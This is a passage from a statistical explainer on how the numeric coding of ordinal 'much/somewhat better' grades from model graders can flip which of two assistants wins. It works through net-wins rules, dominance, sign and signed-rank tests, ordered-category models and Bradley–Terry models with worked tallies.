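| 2 | −1 | −0.05 | B | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 3 | −5 | −0.25 | B | 0.41 | 0.09 |

The winner changes at *k* = 1.75. With 20 items, every mean is within one standard error of zero, so the company shouldn't be confident in either winner. But the reversal would remain in a larger sample with the same proportions. The last column assumes 400 such items, which leaves the means unchanged and shrinks the standard errors. A would be ahead by 3.3 standard errors at *k* = 1, and B would be ahead by 2.8 at *k* = 3, so a t-test would find a significant lead for A under the first coding and for B under the second.

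In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) write that public leaderboards also routinely treat ordinal scores from model graders as interval data, and that collecting more data can't fix the error. Their experiment doesn't show how large this error is. On MT-Bench, a simple ranking and a corrected one disagreed on about one pair of models in ten, but the correction was for the order of the answers, their length, and graders' preference for models from their own family.

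### The net-wins rule

The company can find out whether its result depends on *k* without trying different values. First, count every win as 1 and every loss as −1, whatever its strength. This gives the net wins, 10 − 7 = 3. Each "much better" should have counted as *k*, so it is still owed *k* − 1, and each "much worse" still has to lose the same amount. The correction is therefore *k* − 1 times the net strong wins, which are 1 − 5 = −4:

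total = net wins + (k − 1) × net strong wins = 3 − 4(k − 1)

A "much better" can't count for less than a "somewhat better", so *k* − 1 is never negative. If net wins and net strong wins are both positive, A is ahead for every *k*, and if both are negative, B is. If they have opposite signs, the winner changes at the *break-even strength ratio*:

break-even k = 1 − (net wins ÷ net strong wins) = 1 + 3/4 = 1.75

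The system with more wins is ahead when *k* is below this ratio, and the system with more strong wins is ahead when *k* is above it. If both systems have the same number of strong wins, *k* has no effect on the total. If they have the same number of wins overall, the system with more strong wins is ahead for every *k* above 1.

The first row below is the company's tally, and the others are invented. Each has 20 items.

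| Much better | Somewhat better | Same | Somewhat worse | Much worse | Net wins | Net strong wins | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 | +3 | −4 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 | +3 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 3 | 1 | +8 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | +3 | +2 | None |

In the second row, A wins under WildBench's ratio of 2, but B wins under Arena-Hard's ratio of 3. In the third, B wins only if A's one large loss outweighs its nine small wins. That weighting is unlikely for most tasks, though a company might accept it if the large loss meant destroying a customer's records. In the last row, A wins under any ratio.

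The break-even ratio is uncertain when there are few items. If the grader had called one of the company's five "much worse" items "somewhat worse", the ratio would have been 2 instead of 1.75. The net strong wins come from only six items, split five to one, and six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time.

The rule also counts a loss as much as a win of the same strength. This makes sense when asking which of two assistants gives better answers, because the result shouldn't depend on which one the company calls A. But a company replacing an assistant that its customers already use may care more about answers that get worse, since customers will notice them. If every loss counted *L* times as much as a win and *k* were 1, A's total would be 10 − 7*L*, and B would be ahead once *L* exceeded 1.43. With a large enough *L*, a single loss could outweigh all the wins, so a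 company that weights losses more heavily should set the weight before it sees the grades.

### Three strengths of grade

On a seven-grade scale, there are slight, moderate and strong differences. Code them as 1, *m* and *k*, with *m* at least 1 and *k* at least *m*. The same reasoning then gives three terms:

total = net wins + (m − 1) × net wins of at least moderate strength + (k − m) × net strong wins

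If net wins, net wins of at least moderate strength, and net strong wins all have the same sign, no symmetric coding can reverse the result. Checking only net wins and net strong wins isn't enough. Suppose A has 7 slight wins and 2 strong ones, and B has 1 slight win, 5 moderate wins and 1 strong one. A leads by 9 − 7 = 2 in net wins and by 2 − 1 = 1 in net strong wins, but its net wins of at least moderate strength are 2 − 6 = −4. With codes of 1, 2 and 3, A's wins total 7 + 6 = 13 and B's total 1 + 10 + 3 = 14, so B is ahead. With codes of 1, 2 and 5, A's wins total 7 + 10 = 17 and B's total 1 + 10 + 5 = 16, so A is ahead.

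A more general version comes from economics, where researchers often analyse surveys of life satisfaction. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, split the scale in two at each cut point and calculate a result for each split. The result under any numeric coding of the scale is a weighted sum of these split results, where each weight is the size of the step between codes at that cut point. If the split results all have the same sign, the result has that sign under every order-preserving coding. If their signs differ, a coding with a large enough step at the right cut point can reverse the overall result.

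### Ranking several systems against one baseline

Evaluators often compare several systems against the same baseline and rank them by their average grades. Suppose the company grades three new assistants, P, Q and R, against the one it uses now.

| Grade against the baseline | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Somewhat better | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Same | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Somewhat worse | 3 | 3 | 3 |
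| Much worse | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To see which rankings depend on the coding, count how many grades each assistant has at or above each level:

| At or above | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Somewhat better | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Same | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Somewhat worse | 18 | 17 | 16 |

P has more than Q in every row. This is called *stochastic dominance*. One system dominates another if its share of grades at or above each level is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one level. P will have a better average than Q under every order-preserving coding, including codings that count losses more than wins. Any such coding starts with a value for the lowest grade and adds a positive amount for each step up. P has more grades above every step, so each amount adds more to P's average than to Q's.

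Neither P nor R dominates the other, because R has more large wins and P has fewer losses. With a strength ratio of 2, as in WildBench's coding, P's total is 8 and R's is 7, so P would rank first. With a ratio of 3, as in Arena-Hard's coding, P's total is 10 and R's is 11, so R would rank first.

R doesn't dominate Q either, but R is ahead under every symmetric coding with *k* above 1, because the two have equal net wins and R has more net strong wins. Only an asymmetric coding can put Q ahead, and if the other codes are 2, 1, 0 and −1, "much worse" would have to be coded below −7. An evaluator who has decided to count wins and losses equally can therefore compare net wins and net strong wins, and needs the stricter dominance test only if that decision is in doubt.

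The net-wins rule for two systems is a special case of dominance. B's grades relative to A are A's grades reversed, so B has 5 much better, 2 somewhat better, 3 same, 9 somewhat worse and 1 much worse. A's tally dominates B's exactly when A's net wins and net strong wins are both zero or more and at least one of them is positive.

Dominance compares whole tallies, so its result can differ from that of an item-by-item comparison. Suppose P's grades on three items are "somewhat better", "much better" and "same", and Q's grades on those items are "same", "somewhat better" and "much better". Their tallies are identical, but P has the better grade on two of the three items.

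Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, argue that researchers should check for dominance before comparing averages at all. In their invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad:

| | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

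With answers coded from 1 to 5, the students average 3.62 and the Marines 2.75, so the students seem sadder. But more Marines are always sad. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that switching to a rank-based test doesn't help, since it also reduces each group to a typical level. Still, the order of the averages isn't easy to reverse here. If the first four answers keep their codes, "always" would have to be coded above 13.7 for the Marines to have the higher average. When neither group dominates, some coding would reverse the ranking, but the evaluator still has to judge whether anyone would use it.

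### Unequal spreads

The errors so far have come from choosing the wrong step sizes, but averages can also mislead when the steps are equal, as psychologists have shown with ratings. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three leading psychology journals that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for rating scales that run from, say, strongly disagree to strongly agree. Every article that analysed ordinal data (68 in total, according to the statistics tutorial *Ordinal Models*) used a *metric model*, which treats the category numbers as distances.

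Practice varies between fields. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reviewed 94 papers from the 2024 conference on human–computer interaction. Of the 309 comparisons between two groups of ordinal data, 84 used t-tests. Of the 257 broader tests, 71 used analysis of variance, the equivalent of the t-test for several groups. Many of the remaining tests used ranks.

Liddell and Kruschke showed that metric models can find a difference where there is none, miss a real one, or reverse it. One cause is a difference in spread. Suppose graders rate each answer from 1 to 5 according to its underlying quality, with cut points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so the steps are equal. One system is steady and the other is erratic, and the quality of each system's answers follows a bell curve. The table compares the steady system with three versions of the erratic one:

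| System | True average quality | Standard deviation | Average rating | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.0 | 1 | 3.93 | |
| Erratic, equally good | 4.0 | 3 | 3.49 | False alarm |
| Erratic, better | 4.5 | 3 | 3.72 | Reversal |
| Erratic, better still | 5.0 | 3 | 3.93 | Missed difference |

The erratic system's best answers can't score above 5, however good they are, but its bad answers can fall to 1. The scale's upper limit therefore cuts off more than its lower limit does, which lowers the average rating. A figure in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* illustrates all three errors by plotting the average rating for different combinations of true average and spread.

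Liddell and Kruschke found real examples in film ratings. In their data, *Miss Sloane* had 1,201 ratings, of which 66% were five stars and 15% were one star, which suggests a wide spread of opinion. For some pairs of films, a t-test and an *ordered probit* model, which estimates the average and spread of the underlying opinions, put different films ahead. In one such pair, reported in *Ordinal Models*, the t-test put one film ahead by 0.14 standard deviations and the ordered probit model put the other ahead by 0.20. Both differences were statistically significant.

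The t-test may still have picked the right film. The ordinal model assumes that opinions follow a bell curve, and uses that assumption to estimate how much the five-star voters liked the film beyond what five stars can show. Opinions about a divisive film may instead form two groups, fans and detractors. The ordinal model fitted the ratings much better than the t-test's model did, but ratings alone can't show how opinions vary among people who gave five stars. *Ordinal Models* also says that its author cherry-picked the pair, and that nobody knows how often such reversals occur.

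In their tutorial on ordinal models, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) list three causes of error. Two are unequal steps and unequal spreads. The third is that ratings often don't follow a bell curve, especially when people frequently choose the extreme categories. Liddell and Kruschke showed that averaging several ratings doesn't solve these problems, so a company can't avoid them by adding more criteria to its rubric.

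For signed grades, the danger depends on the number of systems being compared. With only two, A and B, unequal spread can't produce the wrong winner by itself. Suppose A's true leads over B follow a bell curve, or any other symmetric curve, with an average above zero, and the cut points are the same distance from zero on both sides. However wide the curve is, A will have more wins than losses and more strong wins than strong losses, apart from chance, so every symmetric coding will put A ahead.

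The company's net wins and net strong wins have opposite signs, so either chance produced the pattern or the true leads aren't symmetric. For example, A may usually be slightly better but occasionally fail badly. Even if all the curves are symmetric, unequal spread matters when an evaluator ranks several systems against one baseline, because a steady system and an erratic one can have the same true average lead over the baseline but different average grades.

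### Rounding within a category

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, found another way for average ratings to reverse a true preference when the steps are equal. In their model, a person values a text at somewhere between 0 and 5 and rounds that value up to get a rating, so anything above 2 and up to 3 becomes a 3.

Suppose every story from one system is worth exactly 3.0, while half of another system's stories are worth 2.1 and half are worth 3.1. The first system's average value is 3.0 and the second's is 2.6. Rounding each value up gives the first system all 3s and the second half 3s and half 4s, so their average ratings are 3.0 and 3.5. The order reverses because rounding adds nothing to the first system's average but adds 0.9 to the second's, which is more than the first system's true lead of 0.4.

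Rounding adds less than one point to any value, so it can reverse the order only when the systems' true averages are less than a point apart. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that such small gaps are common, because new systems are often small improvements on old ones. But the example is extreme. If both systems' values were spread evenly within each category, rounding would add about half a point to both averages and leave the difference between them almost unchanged.

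Rounding also limits what the net-wins rule can guarantee. Suppose "somewhat better" covers leads between 1 and 4 points. A leads by 1.1 on two items, and B leads by 3.9 on a third. A has two somewhat better grades and one somewhat worse, so no symmetric coding can put B ahead. But the true leads add up to 2.2 − 3.9 = −1.7, in B's favour. Kaiser and Lepinteur found little sign of this problem when they measured life satisfaction on both a continuous scale and one with separate categories, which gave almost identical results. A scale with only five signed grades has wider categories, so rounding could matter more.

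Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also tested average ratings on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early large language model. Based on earlier research, they expected five results: people would prefer each size of the model to the next smaller one (three results), could tell human stories from the smallest model's, and could not tell them from the largest model's. Average ratings on a five-point scale showed only two of the five. They also put the largest model significantly ahead of the human writers, which the researchers thought was probably wrong. When annotators instead read a fixed amount of text from two systems and estimated how often they would prefer one to the other, all five results appeared.

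The experiment doesn't show how much of the failure came from the rating scale. The second method also asked annotators to judge whole systems instead of single stories, and to weigh good and bad stories for themselves, which may matter more than the scale. Any average assumes that enough small wins can make up for one disaster. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of a company that might refuse to use a system that sometimes produces offensive text, however good its other answers are. The average would be the wrong basis for that decision even if the grades measured distance perfectly.

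### Differences that the average misses

Averaging can also make an evaluation less likely to detect a real difference. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, measured this loss for human ratings of computer-generated text. They fitted ordinal models to six sets of real ratings to estimate how far apart the cut points were and how much raters and texts varied. They then used these estimates to simulate experiments comparing two systems.

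Howcroft and Rieser simulated experiments with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 raters per text. They set the true difference between the systems to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the average distance between neighbouring cut points, and the level of variation to low, medium or high. For each combination of settings, they ran 100 simulated experiments. They analysed each experiment with a linear model, which treats ratings as distances, and with an ordinal model, and counted how often each model found a significant difference.

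The ordinal model always did better than the linear model, especially when the true difference was small or the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it detected about as many differences as the linear model did with 100. Small differences were typical in the real data, where 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were smaller than 0.75 of the distance between cut points. With 100 texts and three ratings each, only the ordinal model had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, unless the ratings varied little.

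These results probably favour the ordinal model, because Howcroft and Rieser used the same kind of model to generate the data, and real graders may not behave as it assumes. Every simulated experiment also contained a true difference, so the results don't show how often either method would find a difference where none exists. And the simulations used separate ratings, so the ordinal model may not halve the number of texts needed with the company's signed grades.

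### How often the coding changes the result

Examples show that reversals can happen, but not how common they are. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on life satisfaction and happiness. About 60% of these estimates could change sign under some recoding that keeps the responses in the same order.

Many of these recodings would be bizarre, so Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven each one was. Their measure is the standard deviation of the steps between codes, divided by the largest standard deviation possible. It is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. When people in their main survey described how they used an 11-point scale, the measure averaged between 0.15 and 0.20. Recodings no more uneven than this could reverse about 25% of the estimates.

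Most of the estimates were for background variables such as age or family size, which the papers didn't print. The findings the papers discussed were harder to reverse. Hardly any of those that were significant at the 5% level could be reversed by a recoding within the plausible range.

The same measure can be applied to the company's grades. The steps between its five codes are *k* − 1, 1, 1 and *k* − 1, and the measure works out as |*k* − 2| ÷ (*k*√3):

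| Strength ratio k | Unevenness | System ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.19 | A |
| 1.75 | 0.08 | Neither |
| 2 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0.19 | B |

B is ahead when the steps between grades are equal, but an unevenness of just over 0.08 is enough to put A ahead. That is about half the unevenness Kaiser and Lepinteur found in ordinary survey answers. Ratios of 1.5 and 3 are both within their plausible range. A language model comparing two answers may use its labels differently from their respondents, who were describing their own lives, but the company would need evidence about its own grader to rule out either ratio.

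Recoding changes the relative size of results more easily than their direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the effects of unemployment and income on life satisfaction usually kept their signs, but the ratio between them varied substantially even under plausible recodings. A claim that one assistant improved on the baseline twice as much as another can depend on the coding in the same way. In the earlier example, P's total is four times Q's when *k* is 2 and ten times Q's when *k* is 3, even though P dominates Q.

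### What the defence of averaging covers

Many statisticians think these warnings are exaggerated. Schnuerch and colleagues cite Norman's 2010 article as an example. Norman was replying to reviewers who reject t-tests and similar methods because the sample is small, the data don't follow a bell curve, or the scale is ordinal. He argued that studies going back to the 1930s have consistently found these methods robust to all three problems, so researchers can use them without fear of getting the wrong answer.

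"Robust" here usually means that a test's error rates stay close to what they should be. To check this, a researcher can draw two samples from the same uneven population, run a t-test, and repeat this thousands of times. If the test reports a difference at the 5% level about 5% of the time, it is robust to that kind of unevenness. By this standard, the company can probably run a t-test on grades that take only five values if it has a reasonable number of items.

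Other evidence supports the defence. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite a 2004 study by Ferrer-i-Carbonell and Frijters, which found that linear and ordinal models gave similar results for life satisfaction. In their own data, about 95% of the estimates that were significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any order-preserving recoding. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were much more fragile, even under plausible recodings. Not all the evidence on error rates supports the defence. According to Schnuerch and colleagues, a 1998 study by Nanna and Sawilowsky found that a rank-based test had better error rates than the t-test on rating data and detected more real differences.

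Norman's argument and Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms can be reconciled, because a t-test can be right about average ratings and still mislead an evaluator about average quality. In the example of the steady system and the equally good erratic one, the average ratings are 3.93 and 3.49, so a t-test that reports a difference between them is correct about the ratings. The result is a false alarm only if the evaluator takes it as a difference in average quality. Robustness studies that draw both samples from the same population can't reveal this error, because the two groups then have the same spread as well as the same average.

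The defence also doesn't cover the direction of the average when small wins favour one system and large wins favour the other. In the 400-item example, the t-tests at *k* = 1 and *k* = 3 gave opposite winners, yet both could have perfect error rates, since each correctly describes the average under its own coding. To choose between A and B, the company has to decide whether a "much worse" answer counts for more than 1.75 "somewhat worse" ones, which a t-test can't determine.

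## Analysing the grades without assuming equal spacing

The company can analyse its 20 grades with several standard methods that don't require it to specify a strength ratio. These methods don't all put the same system ahead, because some of them use an implicit ratio.

### Counts and the win rate

Counting the grades assumes only that the grader used each label the same way throughout. The company's counts for A, from much better to much worse, are 1, 9, 3, 2 and 5. These counts are enough for some decisions. For example, a company that can't tolerate large failures may only need to know that A did much worse than B on a quarter of the items.

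To get a single figure, evaluators often use the *win rate*, which counts each tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ items = (10 + 1.5) ÷ 20 = 0.575

The win rate is 0.5 plus the ratio of net wins to twice the number of items, so it is above 0.5 whenever net wins are positive. Its standard error here is about 0.10, which gives a rough 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.78.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that the win rate is the right target when a grader can order answers but can't measure them. A win rate keeps its meaning if the grader's scale shifts or bunches up at the top, and it answers the practical question of how often one system would beat the other on a new prompt. Sood accepts the drawback that a narrow win counts the same as a large one, and warns that a win rate can't show whether a system meets a safety threshold.

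Sood also writes that a win rate of 0.63 means one system beats the other about 63% of the time. That is true only if there are no ties. A's win rate is 0.575, but A won only 50% of the items. A system with 3 wins, 17 ties and no losses would also have a win rate of 0.575, and a company would probably see that as a very different result. The evaluator should therefore print the wins, ties and losses next to the win rate.

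The number of ties is itself informative. In Sood's data, a model grader scored each answer separately, and an evaluator could subtract the two scores for each prompt. There were ties on 12 of 14 prompts when a system was compared with a clone of itself, but on only 2 of 20 when it was compared with an unhelpful version.

### The sign test

The *sign test* can be used to check whether A's ten wins to seven could be luck. It treats each item with a winner as a coin toss. If neither system were more likely to win, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 7 in 17 tosses would be 0.63, so the company has almost no evidence that A wins more often. A would have needed to win 13 to 4 to bring that chance below 0.05.

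The test assumes that the items are independent and that the grader got the direction right. It assumes nothing about the size of any difference, so the grader could use "much better" differently on every prompt without affecting the result, but the test also doesn't measure how large the differences are.

Leaving out the ties is the usual choice, but there are others:

| Treatment of the three ties | A's record | Two-sided p-value |
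|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 10 of 17 | 0.63 |
| Count them all for A | 13 of 20 | 0.26 |
| Count them all for B | 10 of 20 | 1.00 |

The last two rows are the extreme cases, and neither is close to significant, so the ties can't change the conclusion here. Giving each system half of every tie puts A on 11.5 of 20. But testing that score as if it came from 20 coin tosses overstates the noise, because only 17 items could have gone either way, and A's lead falls from 0.73 to 0.67 standard errors as a result.

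If ties are left out, the test uses only the items on which the grader saw a difference. Ten wins and seven losses give a p-value of 0.63 whether there are 3 ties or 983, but with 983 ties the win rate would be 0.5015 and the choice between A and B would hardly matter. Sometimes a tie should count for one side. If the company already uses B and switching would cost money, an equally good answer from A is no reason to switch, so the company could decide in advance to count ties for B.

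The sign test needs many items to detect a modest lead. If A really wins 10 of every 17 decided items, the company would need about 250 decided items to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If 15% of items are ties, it would have to write nearly 300 prompts.

### The signed-rank test and its hidden ratio

Textbooks often recommend the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* for paired data that don't suit a t-test. It uses the strength of each grade as well as its direction. The evaluator sets the ties aside and ranks the remaining items from the smallest difference to the largest, ignoring which system won. Items with equal differences each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied. The evaluator then adds up the ranks of the items each system won.

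The company has 17 untied items. Eleven have a "somewhat" grade and take ranks 1 to 11, so each gets the average rank of 6. Six have a "much" grade and take ranks 12 to 17, so each gets the average rank of 14.5.

| | Somewhat grades | Much grades | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ahead | 9 × 6 = 54 | 1 × 14.5 = 14.5 | 68.5 |
| B ahead | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 × 14.5 = 72.5 | 84.5 |

B is now ahead, whereas the sign test favoured A. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.73, so this result is no more conclusive than the sign test's. Each "much" grade had 14.5 ÷ 6 = 2.42 times the weight of a "somewhat" grade, although nobody chose that ratio. B had to come out ahead because the ratio is above the break-even value of 1.75.

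The 2.42 comes entirely from how often the grader used each label. If *s* items have a "somewhat" grade and *m* have a "much" grade, then

k = 2 + (m − 1) ÷ (s + 1)

For the company, this is 2 + 5/12 = 2.42. The formula uses no information about the answers themselves. The ratio is never below 2, and it rises as "much" grades become more common.

As a result, extra items that favour neither system can change the winner. For a tally of 1 much better, 9 somewhat better, 3 same, 4 somewhat worse and 3 much worse, the formula gives a ratio of 2.21, and A leads by 78.5 to 74.5. Adding ten items, five graded much better and five much worse, raises the ratio to 2.93, and B then leads by 192 to 186.

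With more items, the two tests can give opposite results, both significant. Suppose the company had 400 items, with grades in the same proportions as in its 20. The sign test would put A ahead with a p-value of about 0.001, and the signed-rank test would put B ahead with a p-value of about 0.045. An evaluator who ran both tests and reported only one could name either system as the winner while claiming to have assumed nothing about spacing.

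A common variant ranks the ties with the other grades and then discards them. The "somewhat" grades then get rank 9 and the "much" grades rank 17.5, a ratio of 1.94. B still leads, by 105.5 to 98.5, but the ratio now also depends on the number of ties.

The blog essay *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* criticises the Mann–Whitney test, the version for two separate groups, on the same grounds. If a treatment makes some people better and others worse, the test can still favour one group, using weights that depend on how common each value is. The essay also argues that ordinal methods don't make weaker assumptions. An evaluator who won't say how many small wins make up for a large loss has to assume either that the question doesn't arise or that any answer is acceptable.

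If one system tends to win both the close items and the lopsided ones, it comes out ahead whatever ratio is assumed between the grades. The signed-rank test is then a good choice because it usually detects a real lead with fewer items than the sign test, though it still assumes that a "much" on one prompt is a larger difference than a "somewhat" on another.

### A model with a hidden difference

An *ordered-category model* tries to explain all five counts at once. It assumes that behind each grade is a hidden difference in quality between the two answers, positive when A is better. The hidden differences vary from item to item around an average *d*, and the grade depends on which thresholds the difference passes:

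| Hidden difference | Grade |
|---|---|
| Above c₂ | Much better |
| From c₁ to c₂ | Somewhat better |
| From −c₁ to c₁ | Same |
| From −c₂ to −c₁ | Somewhat worse |
| Below −c₂ | Much worse |

The thresholds are symmetric because swapping the two systems should only reverse the sign of each grade. They don't have to be evenly spaced, since the model estimates *c*₁ and *c*₂ from the data.

To turn this into probabilities, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the hidden differences, usually a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve below *x*, then

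P(much better) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − d)

P(somewhat better) = Φ(c₂ − d) − Φ(c₁ − d)

P(same) = Φ(c₁ − d) − Φ(−c₁ − d)

P(somewhat worse) = Φ(−c₁ − d) − Φ(−c₂ − d)

P(much worse) = Φ(−c₂ − d)

The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed grades for given values of *d*, *c*₁ and *c*₂. For the company's independent items it is

L = P(much better)¹ × P(somewhat better)⁹ × P(same)³ × P(somewhat worse)² × P(much worse)⁵

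Software finds the values that maximise *L*. A positive *d* means that A is better on average, and *d* is measured in standard deviations of the hidden differences.

The company can check the software by estimating *d* by hand from each pair of thresholds. The upper inner threshold lies at the average because A did better on 50% of the items. The lower inner threshold lies 0.385 standard deviations below the average because A did worse on 35%. Zero is halfway between the two, 0.19 standard deviations below the average, so *d* is +0.19.

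In the outer pair, the upper threshold is 1.645 above the average because 5% of the grades are "much better". The lower threshold is 0.674 below the average because a quarter are "much worse". The halfway point between them is 0.49 above the average, and *d* is −0.49.

The model allows only one *d*, but the data call for a positive one near the middle and a negative one at the edges. The best single value is about −0.12, with a standard error of roughly 0.2, and it describes the tally badly:

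| | Much better | Somewhat better | Same | Somewhat worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Expected under the model | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

Moving a symmetric curve to the left or right can't produce a system that wins often and narrowly but loses badly. A standard test of fit gives a p-value of about 0.006, though that test is unreliable with counts this small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.03 when used to check whether the strength of a difference is related to which system won. So the pattern is probably real, but it would be much weaker if the grader had misjudged one or two of the five large losses.

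The same check can be done with a logistic curve, which looks similar to a normal curve. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, shows that if the hidden differences follow a logistic curve, the odds that A does better by at least a given amount, divided by the same odds for B, must be the same at every threshold. The odds that A does better by any amount are 10 to 10, and the odds that B does are 7 to 13, so the ratio is 1.86. The odds that A does much better are 1 to 19, and the odds that B does are 5 to 15, so the ratio is 0.16. The two ratios should be roughly equal if the model fits, but the first is almost 12 times the second.

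If the check fails, the evaluator can try a more flexible version, described in *Ordinal Models*, that estimates a separate effect at each step of the scale. With separate shifts for the inner and outer thresholds, the company's estimates would be +0.19 and −0.49. These reproduce the tally perfectly, but only because the model has as many adjustable numbers as the data have independent counts. Flexible models also need enough responses in every category. In the tutorial's survey of festival-goers' moods, nobody who had recently taken hallucinogens chose either of the two lowest categories, so the data alone couldn't determine those effects.

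Asking why the pattern occurs is more useful. If the five large losses all involve data migration, the company may have two kinds of item that don't share one spread of differences, and a separate model for each kind might fit well.

### Comparing neighbouring grades

Another version, the *adjacent-category model*, takes two neighbouring grades at a time and estimates how likely the higher one is. In Agresti's version for comparisons, if the odds of "somewhat better" against "somewhat worse" are λ to 1, the odds of "much better" against "much worse" are λ² to 1. On a seven-category scale, the odds of the two strongest grades against each other are λ³ to 1.

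Agresti tested the rule on 1958 data from 30 secretaries, who compared five brands of typewriter ribbon two at a time on a seven-category scale. For the best and worst ribbons, the model estimated the odds of favouring the best as 3.4 for a mild preference, 11.5 for a moderate one and 38.9 for a strong one. The actual counts were 1 to 0, 13 to 1 and 12 to 0 in favour of the best ribbon. The model fitted all ten pairs of ribbons well, and so did both cumulative models, which use thresholds on a hidden difference.

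The company's grades don't follow the rule. The odds for the "somewhat" grades are 9 to 2, or 4.5, so the odds for the "much" grades should be about 20, but they are 1 to 5, or 0.2.

Fitting the model anyway gives λ = 0.94, slightly in B's favour. Agresti shows that this model always ranks systems in the same order as their average grades with equal steps (2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for five grades), at least when every system faces the same comparisons. The model doesn't treat these codes as measurements with normally distributed errors, but its basic form still gives "much better" twice the weight of "somewhat better".

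Agresti also found that the sign test and the signed-rank test belong to this family. Each is equivalent to testing for a difference with a model of this kind, but with different weights on the grades. On the company's tally, the weights decide the winner:

| Analysis | Strength ratio in effect | System ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 1 | A |
| Adjacent-category model, equal steps | 2 | B |
| Signed-rank test | 2.42 | B |

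An evaluator can replace the equal steps with other weights, or estimate the weights from the data if there are enough comparisons.

### Several systems and the Bradley–Terry model

With two systems, these models add little to the counts. They are more useful when an evaluator has compared several systems in pairs and wants one ranking.

The starting point is the *Bradley–Terry model* of 1952, which gives each system a strength θ and assumes that

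P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The difference in strength between two systems is the logarithm of the odds that the first beats the second. If P beats Q with odds of 2 to 1, and Q beats R with odds of 2 to 1, the model predicts that P will beat R with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. For this to work, chains of comparisons must connect all the systems. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of these methods, notes that results from two studies can't be combined unless at least one object appears in both. The basic model also gives infinite strength to a system that wins every comparison, but statisticians have methods to keep the estimate finite.

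The original model has no ties. Rao and Kupper added them in 1967 with a threshold, so that a comparison is a tie when the hidden difference is close enough to zero. This is the ordered-category model with three grades and a logistic curve. In 1970 Davidson proposed a different formula:

win : tie : loss = π_A : ν√(π_A π_B) : π_B

where π is e^θ and ν controls how common ties are. For the company, 10 wins, 3 ties and 7 losses give odds of 10 to 7 in A's favour and a ν of 0.36. As *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains, Davidson's formula separates the question of whether there is a winner from the question of who it is, whereas in Rao and Kupper's model the threshold affects both.

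People who evaluate language models commonly skip these extensions and count a tie as half a win and half a loss, according to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), which describes Davidson's model as more natural. This often makes little difference. In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna compared six European universities two at a time, and between 19 and 67 of them had no preference on each pair. Splitting the ties put London 0.982 ahead of Stockholm, a model with a tie threshold put it 0.998 ahead, and the ranking stayed the same. Cattelan warns that the results can differ more when ties are common.

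A cruder shortcut counts each tie as one full win and one full loss. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses it to rank arguments. This gives a tie twice the weight of a win, which makes the systems look closer together and the sample look larger than it is. On the company's grades, the odds in A's favour would be 13 to 10, or 1.30, compared with 1.35 if ties are split and 1.43 under Davidson's model.

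Tutz (1986), in *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response*, extended the model to graded preferences, with ties as a special case, and Agresti developed the two versions already described. The difference between two systems' strengths takes the place of *d*, and all the pairs share the same thresholds. Because of this sharing, the model needed only seven estimated numbers for the 60 independent counts in Agresti's ribbon data, four for the ribbons and three for the thresholds. Sharing also makes the model easier to test, since thresholds that suit one pair may not suit another. Free software for fitting such models includes the R package *ordBTL* (RDocumentation, 2014), which can also estimate an effect for the order of the answers.

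All these models assume a single ranking, but real comparisons can be circular. Suppose three systems rank A, B, C from best to worst on the first item, C, A, B on the second and B, C, A on the third. Then A beats B on two items out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength and hide the cycle. Evaluators should therefore look at the win rate for each pair before combining the results into one ranking.

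### Adding the grader and the items

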